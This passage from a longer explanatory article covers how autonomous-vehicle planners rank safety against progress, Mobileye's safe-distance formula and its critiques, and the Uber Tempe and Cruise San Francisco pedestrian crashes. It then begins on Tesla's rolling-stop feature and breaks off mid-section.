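
Slowing down gently has an average violation almost eight times that of keeping going, though it looks more considerate. If the designers accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting someone, the car keeps going, since that plan breaks no other rule. If they accept only a smaller chance, the car moves over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a deviation of 1 metre, and otherwise makes an emergency stop for people standing on the pavement. The car may also slow down gently, for example if the designers look only at the worst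 case and set the threshold between 175 and 225.

The threshold reintroduces the kind of trade that the ranking was meant to prevent. The car that keeps going accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian at 54 km/h so that it can stay in the middle of its lane. Unlike a penalty weight, which counts each added unit of risk equally, the threshold ignores risk up to a limit and allows no amount of progress to justify exceeding it.

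A strict-sounding threshold can also permit a lot of risk if it applies to short plans. If every five-second stretch of driving may carry a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, a car that always used its full allowance would crash about once every 1,400 hours, because each hour contains 720 such stretches.

### Who chooses the ranking

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers would settle the remaining details. Their result about refinements fits this division, because a manufacturer can add comfort rules at the bottom of the ranking without overturning a preference the regulator has fixed. A country could likewise refine a shared international rulebook for local law.

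They treat it as settled that human safety ranks first, and the order of the other rule groups as open to discussion. Researchers rank reaching the destination differently. The 2019 paper's illustration of a robotaxi's rule groups puts progress at the bottom with comfort. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank arriving on time above keeping to the lane. The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for planners, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may outrank the rule against driving towards oncoming traffic.

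A regulator could also use a ranking to test cars. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) proposes a pass/fail check on a recorded drive. The drive fails if the researchers' software can find another way to control the car that would have violated the ranked rules less. The check works without access to the manufacturer's code, but it requires agreement on the rules.

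That agreement would have to cover how to measure violations as well as how to rank the rules. Two regulators could rank the speed limit identically and still get different behaviour if one counted only the time a car spent above the limit and the other also counted how far above it the car went. Someone must also choose each threshold, and for the collision rule that means stating in public how much risk to people is acceptable.

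### Finding the best plan in time

The 2019 paper defines which outcome is better but does not give a fast way to find the best one. The standard method finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule, fixes that value as a constraint, and then does the same for each rule down the list. This is slow when there are many rules, and an early mistake restricts every later step.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) solve for all the rules at once in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually get past the obstacle". It also gives a number for how far a trajectory satisfies or breaks each condition, so a formula can serve directly as a rule. A 2025 survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception,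 Prediction, and Planning*, reports that researchers have already translated some German motorway rules into related logics.

Halder and colleagues point out that an exact ranking is too sensitive to tiny differences. A plan that scores 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second beats one that scores 3.006 and 2. They therefore group the scores into numbered intervals, so that violations in the same interval tie. They can then combine all the rules into one total. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, and the rules rank collisions first, progress second and lane-keeping third:

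total = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The plan with the lowest total ranks first. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 0, 1 and 1 on the collision, progress and lane rules, for a total of 5. Staying in the lane and making little progress scores 0, 5 and 0, for a total of 20. A plan that ends in a collision scores 1, 4 and 0, for a total of 48. These multipliers are penalty weights, but they can't produce the trades described earlier because the progress score stops at 6 and the lane score at 3. Together they add at most 27, less than the 32 for a collision.

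The intervals work like thresholds and can reverse the exact ranking. In the same example, the exact ranking places one plan above another because it makes slightly more progress, even though it strays from the lane more. If both progress scores fall in the same interval, the plan that strays less ranks higher. A designer would probably want that here, but wide intervals can also let the car break a higher-priority rule more than necessary.

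Halder and colleagues tested a 12-rule version on 1,750 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. The vehicle's physical limits came first, collisions second and keeping to the schedule last. Their method took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, versus 4.9 seconds for the one-rule-at-a-time method. The slower method found no usable plan in 51.3% of the scenarios, and in the rest the two produced plans of nearly equal quality. Both methods used the same solver, which generates random candidate plans, but the slower one had to discard every candidate that did not exactly match the best value already found for the higher rules. Its failures may therefore be due more to its use with that solver than to the one-rule-at-a-time approach in general. The new method is also still too slow for the test itself, in which the car makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

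The car in these tests still drives, even though its schedule is the lowest priority. Its collision rule is pass/fail, and the planner assumes that everyone else will keep their current velocity, so any plan that avoids those predicted positions scores zero on collisions, just as parking does. The score doesn't include the chance that a pedestrian will suddenly step off the kerb.

Penlington and colleagues also use a weighted sum, but they change the weights during the search. For three rules, with r₀ at the top, the sum in their original version is

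λ³r₀ + λ²r₁ + λr₂

As λ grows, the higher rules come to dominate the lower ones. Setting λ to a huge value from the start would give the lower rules too little weight to guide the search. The October 2026 revision of the paper, which names the method Lexicographic Descent, shows this in a two-rule toy problem with 10,000 random starting points. The search reached the best answer from only 2.5% of those points when the weights diverged quickly, but from all of them when the weights diverged very slowly. Knox and colleagues' suggestion of raising the crash penalty as a car learns rests on a similar idea.

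The revised paper compares the method with the older one-rule-at-a-time approach on 150 recorded scenes from Waymo's dataset, using five rules. The two approaches tied in 117 scenes. Most of the older approach's violations came from a few of the other 33 scenes, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

The researchers also built 15 variants of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The left lane is free, and changing lanes is the better choice because arrival ranks above lane-keeping. The older method kept the car in the queue every time. Lexicographic Descent moved it to the left lane in 14 variants and gave the better result in 13. In one of the remaining two, the car briefly broke the speed limit. In the other, the vehicle cutting in forced it onto the hard shoulder.

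The older method has better average scores on the two highest-ranked rules. Its average violation of the first rule, which covers collisions and safe clearance, was 0.000056, compared with 0.0038 for Lexicographic Descent. It never broke the second rule, which forbids leaving the correct carriageway, while Lexicographic Descent's average violation was 0.051. If the ranking applies to these averages instead of to each variant separately, the older method ranks higher because of the first rule, and its much worse record on arriving doesn't affect the result.

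## Mobileye's formula for a safe distance

A planner that uses weights or rankings compares each plan's safety with the progress it makes. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, uses a hard constraint instead. While the car keeps a safe distance from everyone else, its planner can pursue the destination freely. Once a distance becomes too short, the car must respond in a set way, however much progress it loses.

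Mobileye's researchers chose this design because of a problem with crash penalties. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car learning to overtake, where ordinary attempts score between −1 and 1. Keeping the chance of a crash below one in a billion requires a penalty of well over a billion points, which again gets in the way of learning. Even with a penalty of exactly a billion, the standard deviation of the score would be about 30,000 points, enough to hide the differences between ordinary attempts. The researchers therefore took safety out of the learned part of the software. The learned part picks what they call "Desires", such as a target speed and which cars to let go first. Conventional code then looks for the trajectory that best fits these without breaking a hard constraint.

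### Five rules and a required response

A year later, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defined such constraints in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It is their interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when they could harm others. They start from five common-sense rules:

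1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Under the mathematical definitions, a green light doesn't entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction. Near a blind corner, the car may assume that nobody hidden is moving faster than a set limit, but it has to drive slowly enough to cope with anyone moving at or below that limit.

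Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side on a motorway are too close lengthwise, but there is no danger until one drifts towards the other. The driver who drifts must then stop drifting. If a car closes in on another from behind, it has a short response time during which it must not accelerate beyond a set limit. It must then brake at a set minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

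Unlike the hard constraints in the delivery-truck example, RSS rarely leaves the planner without options, because it restricts the car's actions, not its situation. If another driver makes the gap too short, the car can still comply by braking. The responses to several cars don't conflict either, because each nearby car sets an upper limit on acceleration and the car stays within the lowest limit.

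### The distance behind another car

The safe distance has to prevent a crash even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows and the rear car responds as poorly as it allows:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

- d is the minimum safe gap between the two cars.
- v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during that time.
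- b is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

The terms vρ and ½aρ² add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the next term is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

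d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column assumes that every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | 2.8 s | 1,180 |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1.8 s | 1,760 |
| Response time 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | 1,600 |
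| No limit on the front car's braking | 81.5 m | 4.1 s | 840 |
| Own braking at least 1 m/s², as on ice | 238 m | 11.9 s | 300 |

Assuming that cars brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 lets the lane carry 50% more cars. But a car that keeps the resulting 36.3-metre gap and brakes at only 4 m/s² can hit the car in front at 46 km/h without breaking the distance rule. The car may not shorten the gap to make faster progress, but whoever chooses the numbers has already traded safety against traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers, and between dry roads and snow.

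### What the proof covers

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car starts from a safe gap, which is by definition long enough for the worst case the model allows. If the gap later becomes too short, the rear car brakes as required and either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the front car. The same argument then applies again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to lane changes, junctions and hidden road users, and conclude that no collisions can occur if everyone follows the rules.

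The proof assumes that other road users stay within the set limits, that the car's brakes and computers work, and that the car perceives the scene correctly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car can't guarantee it won't hit a vehicle ahead that it hasn't detected. A recognition failure can therefore make the car violate the constraint even when the formula and all its numbers are right.

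Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one accident from such failures per billion hours of driving. Checking a perception system to that standard directly would take more than a billion hours of data. They propose three separate sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and the same for a false alarm, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most

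6cp²

Here c measures how much the systems' errors coincide, and equals 1 if the errors are independent. With p at one in 100,000 per hour and c = 1, the bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours, and engineers can check each system with roughly 100,000 hours of data. But if two systems always fail together, c rises to 100,000 and the vote is no more reliable than a single system. The researchers argue that errors seldom coincide, because in bad weather a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report ones that aren't there. They give no measurement of c.

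*AutoAgent0* (2026), a newer system, also checks the car's plans using a detector independent of the driving model. Its trajectory checker is rule-based but doesn't use Mobileye's formula. In simulation, the full system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, the car avoided a crash by stopping but then found no acceptable way forward.

### Blame instead of harm

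A car surrounded by traffic can't prevent other cars from hitting it, and it can only be sure of avoiding that position by staying parked. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though it may still be in one. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) likewise states the guarantee that a car following the policy won't be responsible for an accident.

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible. The rule does not depend on how likely the pedestrian was to step out or how badly the impact would injure them, the two quantities that determined which plan the car chose in Wongpiromsarn's example of people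 standing near the kerb.

The fifth rule requires the car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. If a driver cuts in and keeps coming, the car meets its basic duty by holding its lane, but it must also brake or steer away if that would prevent the crash. While doing so, it must still respond to everyone else as the rules require, which is a separate condition from obeying traffic law. The car therefore can't avoid a severe crash by causing a slight one with somebody else. Censi and colleagues encoded this preference as two ranked collision rules.

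Sometimes no one is clearly to blame. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment. The follower can't stop and hits the stationary vehicle. But the follower was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance too, and the car that swerved wasn't involved in the collision. At 30 m/s, the follower would need a gap of about 45 metres to avoid this, even if it braked at 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such a gap as incompatible with normal motorway driving.

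The theory is also less rigorous about blame. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, treats the absence of collisions as a theorem but offers only an informal argument about responsibility, because the principles of responsibility have no formal definition. It still describes such arguments as useful for assigning liability and explaining a car's behaviour to the public.

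### Ice, slopes and better brakes

Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, funded a detailed critique of the distance formula. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed that the formula works in common situations. They also found that it can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares where the cars come to rest.

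This can occur when the rear car has better brakes. If the braking rates in the earlier example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, the formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 metres. But the rear car gains 3 metres on the front car during the response time and another 4.5 before their speeds match, so it needs 7.5 metres. The 2017 proof covered only cases where the front car could brake harder. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for this case and use the larger of the two distances.

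Uncertainty about the road is harder to fix. Slopes, worn brakes and wet tyres all change how quickly a car can stop, and the front car may be on cleared tarmac while the car behind is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different braking assumptions and got results from 1.4 to 727.2 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep such a long gap that it would be useless on a dry summer day.

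The 2017 paper had already allowed different values for different road conditions. Koopman and colleagues develop this by dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car could still choose the wrong domain. Clues could help it choose, so that it switches to a more cautious domain near a bridge in freezing weather or when a ball rolls into the street. But if it doesn't realise the road may be icy, it will rely on a proof meant for other conditions.

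Long safe distances cause another problem if the car brakes sharply whenever it breaches one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, acknowledge that strong braking without warning can be dangerous. They propose a version of the formula for human drivers that starts braking earlier and more gently, with a safe distance calculated for that gentler braking. Conventional emergency braking instead reacts to the time left before impact at current speeds. If a car travelling at 10 m/s is 3 centimetres behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s, impact is 3 seconds away, so a system that triggers at 2 seconds does not brake.

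They estimate that the gentler system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. They derived that figure from assumptions about how often sensors and other components would fail, not from a road trial. By comparison, an insurance institute's study had found that cars with existing warning and braking systems had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

RSS's conservatism remains useful on the road but can be a drawback in testing. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous scenes to test planners, builds on RSS but finds RSS's distances too cautious for exploring critical situations, so it also uses a distance based on physical limits.

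### A standard for the assumptions

The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in a safety model. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the difficulty of choosing these assumptions with the question of whether a driver should expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump sideways into traffic at any moment.

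The standard applies to safety models in general, and developers still have to find suitable numbers. Two developers could consider every assumption on the list and still choose different following distances. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive limits on other road users' motion from driving data. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and checking such values. IEEE has since approved an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025. IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee overall safety.

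### When the planner runs on a remote server

Response time is one of the few numbers in the formula that engineers can measure on their own car, and it can change during a drive. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied a car that can send its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a 5G network. In simulation, the response time was 0.319 seconds when the car planned on board and 0.450 seconds when the server did the planning. With the speeds and braking rates of the first example, the longer response time raises the safe distance from 34.7 to 38.8 metres.

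Dehler and colleagues add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous. In this state, the gap is too short for remote planning but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own planner and respond. The car keeps using the server but starts running that planner at a low rate. This preparation cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds.

In eight drives on roads in Ulm, Germany, the car entered the guarded state and returned to safe seven times without having to switch. Six times the situation went from guarded to dangerous, so the car had already prepared its own planner. Four times it went straight from safe to dangerous, leaving the car no time to prepare. The researchers had added 0.3 seconds to the response times to make critical situations easier to stage.

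Dehler and colleagues measured safety by how long the car used remote planning in situations that RSS classes as dangerous, not by crashes. A method that uses RSS to decide when to switch back should do well on that measure. They also used response times that the car met in only 99% of simulated tests. They consider this sufficient because the software runs about ten times a second and the next cycle will probably be fast enough. But the proof requires a response time that the car never exceeds, and they estimate that the car would exceed theirs about once every ten seconds.

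## Pedestrians the software did not allow for in Tempe and San Francisco

Penalty weights, ranked rules and Mobileye's distance formula all depend on the software's estimate of who is on the road and where they are going. In two well-documented crashes that estimate was wrong, and the rules the car then followed made the outcome worse. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street.

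### Tempe: a pedestrian with the wrong label

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account of the first crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

Uber's car was a modified Volvo XC90. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself along a test route at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crossing. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

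The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
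| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that came with its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

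Herzberg's past positions showed her moving towards the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it changed its label for her. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", and the software used the goal attached to that label to predict that she would travel along the road instead of across it.

The correct label would have only partly solved the problem. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict their crossing only from their measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. At one point the NTSB attributes even the wrong labels to the absence of a crosswalk. Its fuller analysis is that the software could identify pedestrians but was not designed to anticipate jaywalking.

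Uber had good reason to expect a jaywalking pedestrian. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters.

### One second without braking

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer the car to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. It reclassified the object as a bicycle 0.3 seconds later and predicted that the bicycle would be directly in the car's path. The car could no longer steer around it, and the software registered an emergency.

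Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³ (jerk). The software first responded with "action suppression". It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

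The delay kept the car from braking sharply. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. Passenger comfort was not the reason, since Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017. Needless braking can be dangerous. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, although NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking.

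A rough calculation from NTSB's figures shows that Uber's jerk limit, which restricted how quickly braking could build up, mattered more than the delay. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking with the full grip of its tyres, at about 9 m/s², would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. But under the jerk limit, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Without the delay but with the same limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s mph.

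The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had no such restrictions. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system would probably have done worse. Uber's cars switched this system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

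Uber's braking rule considered only whether a collision could be prevented, so hard braking that could not prevent one had no value under the rule, even if it would have halved the impact speed. In 2019, Censi and colleagues suggested measuring the energy transferred to a person's body. That measure would have favored braking even when the crash was unavoidable.

### What was wrong and what Uber changed

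The wrong labels were a recognition failure. By then the software had detected that a collision was imminent, and it responded as its designers had programmed it to, so the braking was a specification failure.

The error in predicting Herzberg's path has elements of both. The car misjudged where she was going partly because its designers had left jaywalking out of the possible goals of pedestrians and had treated every change of label as a new object. More accurate sensors might have corrected her label, but the software still would not have included jaywalking as a possible goal.

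Uber changed all of these rules. Its software now kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any location. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one. It also worked with Volvo so that the factory system could stay on.

When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the crash. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show which one mattered most.

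Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. At 45 mph a car has to react to hazards much farther away, so the result may not hold at the speed of the crash.

### The operator who was meant to brake

Uber's rule for emergencies relied on the driver, who was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and looked back up about 1 second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.

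The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision, and failure to guard against complacency. People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and they get worse as the machine improves. Uber had nevertheless gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the footage, even though it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy.

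The NTSB also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The operator's inattention does not excuse the braking rule, because Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies to the operator without alerting them.

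### San Francisco: struck by two cars

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had no operators in its San Francisco taxis. The most detailed account of its crash is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote its technical annex. Cruise hired both firms and blacked out parts of the annex as confidential. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the redactions are heavy and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

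At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction, against a red signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

The Cruise software had correctly classified and tracked the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not what might happen if they hit each other.

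The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the next lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Meanwhile, the Cruise car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. Its software lost track of her as she tumbled and did not start braking until 0.25 seconds before contact, when it detected something in the space ahead. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

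Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and a driver in the Cruise car's place would then have needed more than a second to stop. Exponent added that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have stopped in time if it had sent a brake command as late as 0.78 seconds before reaching her, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point.

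### Why the car moved again

The Cruise car came to a stop 1.8 seconds after it hit the woman. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again, with her underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped again, 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a way of stopping, based partly on which side of the car was hit. A frontal collision in these circumstances would have triggered an emergency stop. The software classified this one as a side collision, which it treated as less severe, so it began an "outermost lane stop", searching for a place to pull over at the edge of the road.

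The software inferred the location of the impact from the position of the object it had been tracking just beforehand. Because the woman was lying on the road, the lidar sensors used for this task could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

After a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as if it might be a person, so classifying her as debris would not have caused the car to drive on. Exponent therefore ruled out the software's intermittent classification of her as a cause of the car's movement.

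A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to pull over further. But its stored map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left of the car the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software interpreted as a fault. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good the car had stopped then, since it was programmed to keep driving for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over.

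### When the safe stop does the harm

Cruise designed the pull-over to reach a minimal risk condition, or safe stop, away from moving traffic. This is generally sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. In San Francisco, however, it would have been safer for the car to stay where it first stopped, because pulling over added to the woman's injuries.

Exponent identified the car's misjudgment of which side was hit as the root cause of the movement. That was a recognition failure, as was the wrong map label. There was also a specification failure, because the rules allowed the car to drive on after hitting something that might be a person without first establishing where that person was. This would be dangerous even after a real side collision, since someone knocked down beside a car may end up under its wheels. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would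 have noticed the impact and would not have continued without investigating, but Cruise's software had no equivalent step.

Pulling over is itself a bounded objective, with an end point only a short distance away. The car still caused serious harm because it pursued that objective without checking that the space under the car was clear.

Remote assistance could not have prevented the second movement, because the car paused too briefly for anyone to step in. A useful safeguard would have had to keep the car stationary by default until someone had checked.

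### What Cruise did next

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they were better at detecting people close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", a term engineers use for a very rare situation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise issued a software recall, formally reporting a safety defect to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. According to the recall record *Cruise Llc*, the recall covered 950 vehicles whose collision detection software could wrongly make them try to pull over after a crash. Cruise updated its supervised test cars over the air and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

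Uber's conduct before the Tempe crash helped to cause it, whereas Cruise's worst conduct came after the woman in San Francisco was injured and made it harder for regulators to judge whether the company's other cars were safe. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on the morning of 3 October. In those briefings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video and waited for questions, without mentioning that the car had moved again. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

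The company was even less open with journalists. Its communications team showed them a video that ended at the moment of impact. It also kept telling them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, even hours after senior members of the team had learned that it hadn't. They were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed Cruise for the whole crash and left out the Nissan.

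Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its lawyers did not interview those officials, so this conclusion rests mainly on company documents and the memories of Cruise's staff. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

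## How strictly a car must obey traffic law

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software incorrectly estimated where a person was or where she was going. By contrast, some Teslas rolled through stop signs for about 15 months because the company had programmed them to.

The cars were running Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates. Despite its name, FSD needs a human driver to watch the road and step in. That driver is legally responsible for how the car drives, including any traffic offence.

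### A stop sign with seven conditions

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with NHTSA, sets out how the feature worked. Tesla introduced it in October 2020. A car could pass a stop sign without a full stop only if it met all of these conditions:

- The driver had enabled the feature in the settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
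- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had a good enough view on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Otherwise it rolled through at up to 5.6 mph. Two of Tesla's driving profiles at the time, "Average" and "Assertive", came with a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops", according to The Drive.

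Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). The low speed did reduce the risk, since a car doing 5.6 mph that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in less than a metre. Tesla also knew of no crashes linked to the feature.

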